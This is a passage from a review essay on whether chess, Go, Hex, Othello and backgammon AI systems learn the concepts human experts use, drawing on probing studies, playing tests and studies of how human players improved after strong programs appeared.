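Lomasov and colleagues also don't report results for the raw input or for an untrained network. An experiment by Karvonen and colleagues shows why these controls matter. They trained a network on written lists of chess moves and probed it for castling rights. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of such methods, the probes scored 0.89 out of 1 even on a network with random parameters. Castling rights tend to disappear as a game goes on, so a probe can guess them from the move number.

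### Letting a network play Chess960

Playing strength provides a separate check that needs no labels or probes. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained another 270-million-parameter network on the same collection of positions, this time to predict Stockfish's best move. On Lichess it was rated 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard chess. But in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960.

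Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the opponents explain the difference. Stockfish searches for good moves the same way in both games, whereas people also lose their memorised openings in Chess960. If so, a network that does worse when the pieces are shuffled is behaving quite like a human player, and its weaker play is poor evidence that its concepts are alien. The comparison is rough, because each game has its own pool of players on Lichess. This network is also much weaker than the one Lomasov and colleagues probed, which they report drops to nearly amateur level in Chess960.

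Mészáros and colleagues also tested their network on positions unlike any in its training. They had removed from the training data every position that can only arise when a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens. The network still made legal moves in 97.2% of positions with extra pieces. It solved 54.7% of puzzles with such unfamiliar positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles.

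The most extreme boards had up to 15 white knights. On these, the network's moves were legal 90.2% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. Matching the first choice is a slightly harsh test, since a side with 15 knights may have many good moves, but only 13.8% of the network's moves were among Stockfish's top ten. The network's knowledge of how pieces move seems to carry over to strange positions much better than its knowledge of which moves are good. This fits the idea that strategic knowledge depends more on the training positions than knowledge of the rules does.

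### Why accuracy falls in the deeper layers

Lomasov and colleagues found that their probes were also less accurate deeper in the network. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 85% in layers 2 and 5, and between 50% and 65% in layer 15. They conclude that the representations a network uses to win games diverge from human ones. But they compared layers within a single network rather than weaker and stronger networks, so the result can't show that a network's concepts become less human as it gets better at chess.

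The way they measured accuracy could also explain why it falls with depth. Two of the three probes read only the activations at the chosen move's place in the input. In the early layers, those activations should mostly identify the move. Positions in test suites usually have a best move that illustrates the theme, so a probe for "advance of a, b or c pawns" could do well just by detecting such a move. Near the output, the activations at that place have to produce an estimate of the winning chances, and the identity of the move no longer matters. Accuracy would then fall even if the network represented the concept equally well at every layer. The third probe reads the whole input and its accuracy also falls, but it was never very accurate.

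The information in self-taught networks narrows in a similar way. The probes for threats, material and imbalance got worse in AlphaZero's later layers, although many others levelled off. In Leela, Lin and colleagues found that the features behind a decision increasingly gather on the squares where the candidate moves start and end. Any network that must produce a move or a value will probably drop some general information about the position, however it was trained.

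Layer numbers are an unreliable basis for comparing networks. In the human-imitating Maia-3, the layers that matter for a move shift when only the rating input changes, and Litman found that the size of the shift depends on the tactic. For smothered mate, where a knight mates a king trapped by its own pieces, the shift was 0.30 layers larger for the winning move than for the best alternative in the same position. For sacrifices, there was no clear difference.

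### Networks with different teachers

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included their own network and the self-taught ones. None of the entries below searched ahead.

| Network | Learned from | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | Stockfish's estimates | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy only | Self-play | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value function only | Self-play | 2418 | 95.9% |
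| AlphaZero, policy only | Self-play | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value function only | Self-play | 1992 | 82.0% |

The transformer and Leela's policy are equally strong, but the transformer solves more puzzles. This may be because of how it chooses moves rather than because Stockfish was its teacher. The transformer scores the legal moves one by one, much as a value function chooses a move by scoring the position after each legal move. AlphaZero's value function solves far more puzzles than its policy, even though both belong to the same network, and the transformer has no advantage on puzzles over Leela's value function. The kind of teacher also isn't the only thing that affects playing strength, since Leela and AlphaZero both learned by self-play and are more than 400 rating points apart.

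These results concern playing strength, not concepts, but they identify two strong networks with very different training, the transformer and Leela. A good experiment would run the same probes on both, with the same positions and controls. Stockfish's neural evaluation would be less useful because it draws on the same human knowledge as the transformer's labels. Litman also describes the evaluation's inputs as tens of thousands of features that people picked.

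The Maia networks make a cleaner comparison with Leela. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) reports that Maia, which uses Leela's architecture but learned from human games, predicts people's moves more accurately than Leela does. Changing the training therefore changes the moves even when the rules and architecture stay the same. The original Maia consists of nine networks, each trained on players in a different rating range, according to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024).

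The concepts may stay the same even when the training changes. A network that imitates weak players has to predict their blunders, and detecting an exposed king may help it predict that a player will overlook the danger. Researchers could use probes to investigate this, and *Maia-2* (2024) applied AlphaZero-style probes to a later network in the Maia series. But its scores for yes-or-no concepts can't be compared directly with AlphaZero's, because they use a different measure of accuracy and come from test positions where the two answers aren't equally common.

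Karvonen and colleagues' network learned only from written lists of moves and was never shown a board. Simple probes could still reconstruct the board from its activations with a score of 0.98, but they scored below 0.95 for six of 15 strategic concepts. The location of the pieces follows from the rules and the list of moves, so we'd expect differently trained networks to encode the same information about it. The strategic concepts are a harder test, and the match there is less complete.

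### Measuring similarity directly

All of these comparisons rely on moves, ratings or a list of human concepts. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes a measure that needs none of them, called centred kernel alignment (CKA). A researcher runs the same positions through two networks and records, for every pair of positions *i* and *j*, how similar the first network's activations are (*K*ᵢⱼ) and how similar the second's are (*L*ᵢⱼ). After centring both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, the score is

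CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

The measure equals 1 if the similarities between positions are the same in both networks, and it is close to 0 if they are unrelated. The networks can have different architectures and numbers of activations, so the method would work for Leela and the transformer.

Two networks might still get a high score without sharing any strategic concept. If both merely registered where the pieces stand, both would treat similar boards as similar. Untrained networks would provide a baseline. A stricter test would use pairs of positions that look almost identical but differ in something an expert would notice at once, such as a missing pawn in front of the king.

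## Do systems find the experts' concepts in games without piece values?

Systems may be unusually likely to learn the experts' concepts in chess. AlphaZero's input separates the types of piece, so a network can learn early that queens matter. In Hex, Go, Othello and backgammon, all the pieces are alike, and experts mostly think about where the pieces are in relation to each other.

### The bridge in Hex

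In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. One tries to join the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain, and the other tries to join the left and right edges. Pieces never move or leave the board, and the game can't end in a draw.

The bridge is one of the first patterns that new players learn. Two black pieces form a bridge when they don't touch but have two empty neighbours in common. White can fill only one of these cells per turn, and Black can then fill the other, so Black can always connect the two pieces, whoever moves next.

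This proof involves one exchange of moves in a region of four cells, and it works on a board of any size. Its one gap is that White's move at A might also threaten something else, such as a second bridge that needs the same cell, and Black can't answer both threats.

The rules also make it easy to see why bridges are useful. A bridge can span two rows, and a piece in the second row is linked to the edge in the same way. Four well-placed pieces can therefore guarantee a connection across a 9×9 board, while a solid chain needs at least nine.

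### Testing a Hex system for nine concepts

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) looked for the bridge and eight other concepts in an AlphaZero-style system that Andy Jones had trained on a 9×9 board. Three of the eight, the crescent, the trapezoid and the span, are larger patterns that also guarantee a connection between pieces. Another guarantees a connection to an edge. Two concern ladders, in which the attacker keeps pushing along an edge and the defender has to block every time. The last two are dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and captured cells, which effectively belong to one player already.

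The researchers generated 2,500 boards per concept for the probes. They put the pattern in different places and added random enemy pieces. The boards without the concept had the same numbers of pieces, but the pattern's pieces were scattered. As a control, the researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same fixed way, which keeps all the information but destroys its meaning in Hex. They subtracted the accuracy of probes on the rearranged boards from the accuracy on the real ones. This comparison is stricter than those in most of the chess studies because it discounts information that a probe could read just as easily from a meaningless board.

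Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the system uses the concepts when it plays. For each of the seven concepts that help a player connect, they built 100 positions in which using the concept wins and any other move loses. In the bridge test, for example, White fills one of the two shared cells and Black must immediately fill the other.

By the end of training, the probes detected all these connecting patterns, although they did only slightly better than the control on the two ladder concepts. The system could also use all seven to win. Its results on the playing tests began to improve about halfway through training, before the probe scores did, and they improved sooner with search than with the network's policy alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the concepts and the network picks them up later, as it learns to imitate the search.

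That is plausible, since AlphaZero's training method is designed to work this way. But the search may not have discovered a concept. In these positions a wrong move loses very quickly, so the search can find the right one by trying moves and rejecting those that let the opponent finish a chain, without recognising a bridge as a kind of pattern. The researchers point out that a player could pass every test by interrupting the opponent's nearly completed chain. They also didn't check whether the system plays the wrong move in the positions where the probe fails.

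Where a concept appeared in the network depended on how soon it mattered. Each pattern had a short-term version, in which chains connect it to both edges so that using it wins the game, and a long-term version, in which it stands alone on the board and is only useful later. Probes for short-term concepts did best in the final layers, and probes for long-term concepts in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may need information from the whole board, which takes more layers to collect, or that they are represented near the output because they directly determine the next move. A simpler possibility is that the short-term probes partly detect a nearly finished chain, whatever pattern completes it.

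### What the Hex system didn't bother to learn

Some dead cells are as easy to derive from the rules as the bridge is. Identifying every dead cell is hard in general, but the tests used simple patterns. Good players avoid filling dead cells because it wastes a turn. At the end of training, the system still filled them in about a quarter of the tests.

The likely reason is that AlphaZero's training objective rewards wins but not quick wins, so when every sensible move wins, training doesn't favor efficient ones. In one position where Black had a certain win, 49 of 100 continuations took more moves than necessary. A concept that follows easily from the rules can therefore be of little use to a system because of what its training rewards.

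The network also had to learn which cells are neighbours, since it received the board as a plain list of cells. The researchers compared the weights that its first layer gives to each cell. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. This match only started to improve about halfway through training, after the first improvements in the playing tests. The system was therefore learning which cells are neighbours at about the same time as it learned the strategic patterns that depend on this.

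### Corner sequences in Go

Go players place black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. The empty intersections next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent removes the group from the board by filling its last liberty. The player who occupies and surrounds more intersections at the end of the game wins.

Human Go players have developed many joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner. No known short calculation produces them. AlphaGo Zero, the program that preceded AlphaZero, learned only by self-play, so it could not have copied joseki from humans. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues followed its progress over three days and 4.9 million games. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory, influence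 and keeping groups alive.

The researchers picked five common joseki and recorded when each first appeared. This is fairly weak evidence of agreement, because a sequence can turn up once by accident among so many games. The sequences AlphaGo Zero played most often are more informative. At 10 hours, the most frequent one included a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it was a corner invasion that is also common among professionals, but the program later switched to a previously unknown variation.

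AlphaGo Zero therefore found some human sequences and later switched to others. If strong play leads to these sequences, we would expect a self-taught system to find them. The later switch suggests that at least some of them are stages on the way to better play, or one of several good choices. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a smaller example, based on informal observation. While training on one difficult Go problem, KataGo, a strong open-source program, kept rediscovering known human variations and switching between them.

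Agreement with professionals also stopped growing well before the programs stopped improving. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, trained an open-source version of AlphaZero for Go and compared its choices with moves from 1,000 professional games. The match rate levelled off at about 46% after 125,000 training steps, less than a tenth of the way through training, but the program kept improving for most of the remaining steps.

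### Why are ladders so hard?

A ladder in Go starts with a group that has one liberty left. The defender adds a stone, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. The group has one liberty again, a little further along a diagonal. As *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) explains, this continues until the group either runs into the edge or enemy stones and dies, or reaches friendly stones and escapes. An escape is usually a disaster for the attacker, whose stones are left overextended.

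Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training, even though they are among the first things people learn about Go. A ladder is a capturing sequence that can take dozens of moves to cross the board, but each side has only one sensible move at every step, so beginners learn to follow the diagonal by eye and look at what lies at the end of it. A programmer could write the same procedure as a short loop.

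Tian and colleagues studied how ELF OpenGo learned ladders, using 100 ladder positions from online games that an early version had played. The network's handling of ladders improved with training but fluctuated a lot, and it temporarily got worse each time the researchers lowered the learning rate. Raising the number of simulations per move from 1,600 to 6,400 generally helped, but the program never completely mastered ladders. The early version still beat four of the world's top 30 professionals 20–0. Its evaluation dropped suddenly at some points in those games, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders.

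Tian and colleagues suspect that ELF OpenGo has trouble with ladders because its convolutional network, like AlphaZero's, links only neighbouring points at each layer. The network has 20 blocks with two such layers each, which is enough for information to cross the board, so distance alone can't explain the problem. But to follow a ladder, the network must repeat one small calculation many times, using each result in the next step. It applies the same weights everywhere on the board but different weights in every layer, so each layer has to learn the step separately. Tian and colleagues think the network memorises particular situations instead.

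Search could make up for this by playing the ladder out. However, it goes dozens of moves deep only along lines to which the policy gives high probability, so if the policy hasn't learned ladders, the search will often follow other lines.

If this explanation is right, the difference between the program and a human beginner comes from the learner, since both play under the same rules. Tian and colleagues didn't test the explanation by training another kind of network. AlphaGo Zero was also convolutional, so we can't tell from its slow progress with ladders whether the cause was the architecture or the training method.

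### Go concepts from human comments

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their Go concepts from more than 450,000 comments that reviewers had written on games for a teaching website. They trained probes to predict which Go terms each comment contained. Some of these terms, such as influence, are too vague for a programmer to define, but reviewers use them often.

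The researchers probed two networks, ELF OpenGo and one that had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games. Each score below is the chance that a probe ranks a random position whose comment contains a given word higher than a random position whose comment doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Word in the comment | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
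| Joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari (a threat to capture) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye (empty space that a group surrounds) | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut (a move that separates two groups) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| "Opponents", an ordinary word | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The two networks' scores have a correlation of 0.97 across all the words. This looks like strong evidence that a self-taught network and one trained on people's games learn the same concepts, especially since the networks also differ in architecture, input and strength.

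But some words are easier to predict than others, whatever the network. Comments about joseki usually come early in the game, so a probe could predict them just by detecting that the board is nearly empty. The ordinary word "opponents" also scores higher than most of the Go terms in the table, but that doesn't show that either network has a concept of opponents. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such words score well because they happen to occur alongside certain Go concepts. Go terms were still much easier to predict than ordinary words overall, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained one.

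The researchers also wrote rules to detect four patterns directly on the board: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls (rows of adjacent stones). Probes on ELF OpenGo detected these with an average score of 0.98, mostly in its early layers, while the terms in the comments were easiest to predict from later layers. ELF OpenGo never mastered ladders, so its network can apparently represent a ladder without reliably predicting who will win it.

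### A language model and a single stone

People have also trained language models to play Go and explain their moves. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) tested one, LoGos, after further training on Tomlin and colleagues' comments, Go terms and estimates of winning chances. An atari is a move that leaves an enemy group with exactly one liberty. It is often sente, meaning the opponent has to respond nearby, but sometimes the opponent does better to give up the stones and play elsewhere.

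The researchers built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of one stone. A certain move was atari in the first position of each pair but not in the second, because moving the stone gave the enemy group an extra liberty. This is a good way to separate a concept from things that usually accompany it, because almost everything else stays the same.

The model answered correctly for both positions in only 14.6% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each position. In 58.1% of pairs, it called the move atari both times. Its accuracy also fell with group size, from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58.0% for groups of five or more. Chen and colleagues suggest that it recognises features typical of groups in danger but can't reliably count their liberties.

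The model's use of the word "atari" was also connected to its choice of moves. In the second positions, the move was a serious mistake. In cases where the model clearly preferred one of the two main candidate moves, it preferred the mistake 90.8% of the time when it called the move atari and 50.0% when it didn't. The model rarely had a clear preference, and this is a correlation in a single model. Still, atari follows from the rules by one of the shortest calculations in Go, and training on thousands of human explanations didn't teach the model to do that calculation reliably.

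### Othello without any strategy

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on move lists from 20 million games. The moves were legal but random, so the games contained no strategy. The network had to predict the next move and never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It can't have memorised the games. Othello has four possible first moves, and another network trained only on games that began with three of them still had an error rate of 0.02% on the original test games.

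Knowing what is on each square helps in predicting legal moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate above 20%. A probe with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, had an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, whereas the network records discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the other player. This lets the network use the same calculation to work out legal moves for both sides. When the researchers relabelled the squares in this way, linear probes were right 99.6% of the time.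 Describing the discs by colour, as a human naturally would, had made the information look much less accessible than it was.

The network also uses this information. Nanda and colleagues changed its activations to represent one disc as having a different owner, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. They report that Li and colleagues found similar changes work even for positions that could never occur in a real game.

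The rules almost entirely explain this concept, because the network learned only from legal play. But the concept is only the location of each player's discs. Othello experts also value the corners, where a disc is permanently safe because the opponent can't place discs on both sides of it. The value of corners also follows from the rules, but a network doesn't need to learn it to predict random legal moves.

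### Does Othello-GPT really know the rules?

Critics have suggested that such networks contain many separate local rules rather than a single model of the game. For example, a network might learn hundreds of shortcuts for judging whether a particular square is likely to be playable.

Nanda and colleagues found some evidence that the network does not always work out the board before the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often had the correct moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. This became more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of them are playable, so shortcuts should work well. However, changing the network's record of the board in these positions still changed its moves as expected, so it seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

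*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests the criticism using the network's predictions instead of its activations. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, exactly the same continuations should be legal after both. Compression precision measures how well a network's predictions follow this rule. If the lists lead to different positions, the two distinction scores measure how well the network identifies the continuations that are legal after one list but not the other.

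| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Perfect knowledge of the rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games passes the test almost perfectly. It may still contain shortcuts, but their combined effect is very close to that of the rules. The criticism applies much better to the network trained on championship games, which often treats identical positions differently.

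Probes made a network trained on championship games look better. Li and colleagues read each square from their network with an error rate of 9.4%, far lower than for an untrained network. But that is about six wrong squares per board, enough to get many legal moves wrong.

Systems learn the rules less well from expert games than from random ones. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues had only about 112,000 championship games for training. Experts also avoid bad moves, so their games cover a narrower range of positions and illustrate less of the rules. Training on an equal number of random games would show which factor matters more.

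Methods that search for concepts without starting from a list can miss concepts that a system has learned. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) cites a 2024 report by Robert Aizi in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features of the Othello board. Probes can decode the same board almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoders work much like the method that Lin and colleagues used to extract features from Leela, so when such methods fail to find an expert's concept, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

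### Backgammon and a change of expert opinion

In backgammon, players roll dice to race their checkers around a board, and a checker standing alone can be hit and sent back to the start. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself and reached the level of the best human players. The first version was given little more than the raw board position. Later versions were stronger, but they also received features that Tesauro had written using expert knowledge, so finding those concepts in them would be little evidence that they had learned the concepts through play.

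TD-Gammon's judgments matched those of experts in many positions but not in some openings. With certain opening rolls, experts used to place a lone checker on an important point, hoping to cover it on the next turn. TD-Gammon left that point empty and advanced one of its rearmost checkers instead. Tournament players tried this and largely adopted it. TD-Gammon and the experts differed on how much risk the point was worth, but they may well have valued it for the same reason.

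Once experts had learned from the program, their agreement with it was no longer independent evidence. The same problem affects any comparison with recent Go professionals, many of whom study with computers.

### Sorting the concepts by calculation

The table puts the main concepts from these games in rough order of how much work it takes to calculate them from the rules.

| Concept | Calculation from the rules | What the systems learned |
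|---|---|---|
| Atari in Go | Count the empty points next to a group | A language model often failed when one stone moved |
| Simple dead cells in Hex | Check the surrounding cells | The system avoided them only some of the time |
| The bridge in Hex | Check one exchange of moves | The system represented it and used it to win |
| The contents of an Othello board | Replay the game, changing the colour of trapped discs | Nearly perfect after random games, much worse after expert games |
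| Ladders in Go | Follow a single forced line, sometimes for dozens of moves | Learned late and never completely |
| Corner sequences in Go | No short calculation known | Found by self-play, then partly replaced |
| Opening choices in backgammon | Average over a huge number of dice rolls and replies | Some differed from expert opinion at the time |

If the rules explanation were enough, systems would most reliably learn the concepts that follow most directly from the rules. The bridge and the Othello board fit this fairly well, but dead cells and atari don't. The Hex system had little reason to avoid dead cells, and the language model had learned about Go largely through text. Conversely, AlphaGo Zero found corner sequences that nobody can derive by a short calculation, which is good evidence that some of the agreement between systems and experts comes from the structure of the game.

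Ladders are harder to classify, because the procedure for reading one is short but takes many steps to carry out. People can repeat the same step until they reach the end. A convolutional network has a fixed number of layers and has to learn each step separately, so a ladder is a long calculation for it.

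## Where do strong systems depart from experts?

The stronger player's judgement is usually the safer guide, but ladders in Go are an exception. A system can beat every expert and still have some concepts that are worse than theirs. It may have concepts that experts could learn, play perfectly without any idea that a person could grasp, or lack a concept that amateurs have. Low probe scores in a network's deeper layers can't establish any of these, since the probes may be at fault. Positions where the system and the experts choose different moves provide better evidence.

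### Starting from AlphaZero's own plans

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, revised version published 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and grandmasters lack. A list of human concepts couldn't help them find it, so they started from AlphaZero's search.

In each position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. If the chosen line has a purpose, some combination of the network's activations should be stronger along that line than along a rejected one. The researchers look for a list of weights **v**, one for each activation in a layer, that solves

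minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**⁺(*t*) ≥ **v** · **z**⁻(*t*) for every *t*

where **z**⁺(*t*) is the list of activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and **z**⁻(*t*) is the same for the rejected line. As with the probes, minimising ‖**v**‖₁ pushes most of the weights to zero. (A list made up entirely of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice the calculation needs some margin.) If the purpose of the line is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers skip pairs of lines that the search rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add rejected lines that branch off later, which narrows down the possible solutions.

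The solution is called a concept vector. Another position serves as an example of the concept if the same vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one there.

The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero learned late by taking positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They searched two of the last layers, where activations are slightly more varied for AlphaZero's own games than for grandmasters' games. In layer 19, for instance, the activations span 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games.

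### Is the concept teachable, and is it new?

Many of these vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained this checkpoint to imitate the final version on some of the examples and tested it on others.

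Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had done after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers took the main directions in which the activations vary across human games, and the same number of directions from AlphaZero's games. They then measured how well each set could reconstruct the concept vector:

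novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

A high novelty score shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but it doesn't show that no human knows the concept. Grandmasters may understand an idea but seldom get to play it because their opponents avoid the positions where it works.

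### Four grandmasters take the test

The researchers then gave puzzles to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new ones. Each player saw three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the 2025 version, gives the number of puzzles on which each player found AlphaZero's move. We calculated the totals ourselves.

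| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The published gain for the fourth player is 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 out of 16. With 7 out of 15 it is 9.)

All four improved, but the study is small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this pattern and average can't have an ordinary standard error below about 0.3. The gain might still be more than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published error implies.

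The larger problem is that the study describes no control group. Schut and colleagues randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last tests, but with only four per concept in each, one set could easily have been harder. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that world champions already look for unobvious ideas routinely. That may be true, but players who have just seen a dozen counterintuitive solutions also know that the obvious move is probably wrong.

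As a fairly simple control, some grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions between the two tests, much as some of the student networks trained on random positions. Without this comparison, the results suggest that top players can learn to predict AlphaZero's choices better, but don't establish that the players learned these particular concepts.

### What did the grandmasters miss?

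In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, so that Black would attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. Later in the line, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and gets the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

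The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Yet Schut and colleagues find it hard to say what the concept's puzzles have in common, beyond improving the position of the pieces and exploiting weaknesses in unusual ways. Among known concepts, they linked it to Stockfish's measure of space and to recapturing pieces. Provoking a weakness is also a standard idea. The new part seems to be the combination of these ideas and the judgement that it works in this position.

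On that reading, AlphaZero's advantage lies partly in breaking a principle experts already have when a position is an exception to it. "Don't swap your queen for two minor pieces" is still good advice for someone who can't calculate the consequences, even though AlphaZero's choice in the puzzle is better.

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also point out that AlphaZero learned to play the best move, whereas people often aim for positions that a particular opponent will play badly.

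AlphaZero could put less weight on material than experts do and still have the nearly conventional piece values that McGrath and colleagues found in its value function. Those values are ratios, which put a queen at about nine pawns but don't measure how much a pawn counts against an exposed king. The evidence for the lower weight is mostly qualitative and comes from a study that looked for unusual positions. Researchers could test this directly by asking grandmasters to estimate White's chances in a broad sample of positions, then fitting the same formula to their estimates and to AlphaZero's.

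### Go professionals after AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and Lee later said that AlphaGo's play had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used the program KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. They studied only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from programs. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then improved substantially after 2016.

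Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before strong programs appeared, moves that created a new sequence scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. We calculate from the study's regression that the gap afterwards was 0.09 points, so professionals had become much better at choosing new moves.

Professionals seem to have learned something they could apply in new positions, rather than only memorising what the programs play. Shin and colleagues found that the professionals' moves improved even when they differed from KataGo's choice, as about 60% did. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody had played before. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice improved too.

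The study also has no control group, since every professional could see the programs' games, but ordinary progress can't easily explain a sharp rise after 66 flat years. Using KataGo to score the moves is a bigger weakness, because professionals who merely picked up the general style of strong programs might score a little higher even where their new moves were no better. However, those programs are much stronger than any professional, so most of the improvement is probably real.

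The measurements are of moves, so they don't show which concepts changed. Professionals may have learned new concepts, or they may have kept the old ones and begun to weigh them differently, as backgammon players seem to have done after TD-Gammon.

### Perfect play without an explanation

People can't always learn from good examples alone. The clearest cases are endgame tablebases, which a program builds by working backwards. It first marks every position in which a player has been checkmated. It then marks any position with a move into one of these as a win, and any position where every legal move gives the opponent a win as a loss. It repeats these last two steps until it has covered every position with the chosen pieces.

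In the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook, the queen's side wins almost every time with correct play, but in the hardest positions it needs 31 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program that played this ending from a table. The table covered four million positions, according to *Human Window on the World* (1985) by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI.

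In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino quote Michie's account of two international masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, playing the side with the queen against Thompson's program. Masters can normally win this ending against any human opponent, but these two failed despite many attempts. They wanted to know the main ideas behind the program's defence. Thompson couldn't explain them, and the program couldn't provide them either, because its table contained only positions and moves.

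Everything in the table follows from the rules, but no short calculation gives the result. Comparing mobility correctly ranks a queen well above a rook, but it doesn't help find the next 31 moves. The masters' experience was not enough either, because it came from games against people, who don't defend perfectly. The program's moves were better, but neither the program nor the masters had a concept that explained them.

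During the twentieth century, analysts found endgame positions that a player can win only by making more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Under the normal rules, the opponent could claim a draw after 50 such moves, so the chess authorities introduced exceptions for certain endings. *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks* (Haworth and Velliste, 1998) still described extracting knowledge from endgame databases as a challenge.

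### Michie's human window

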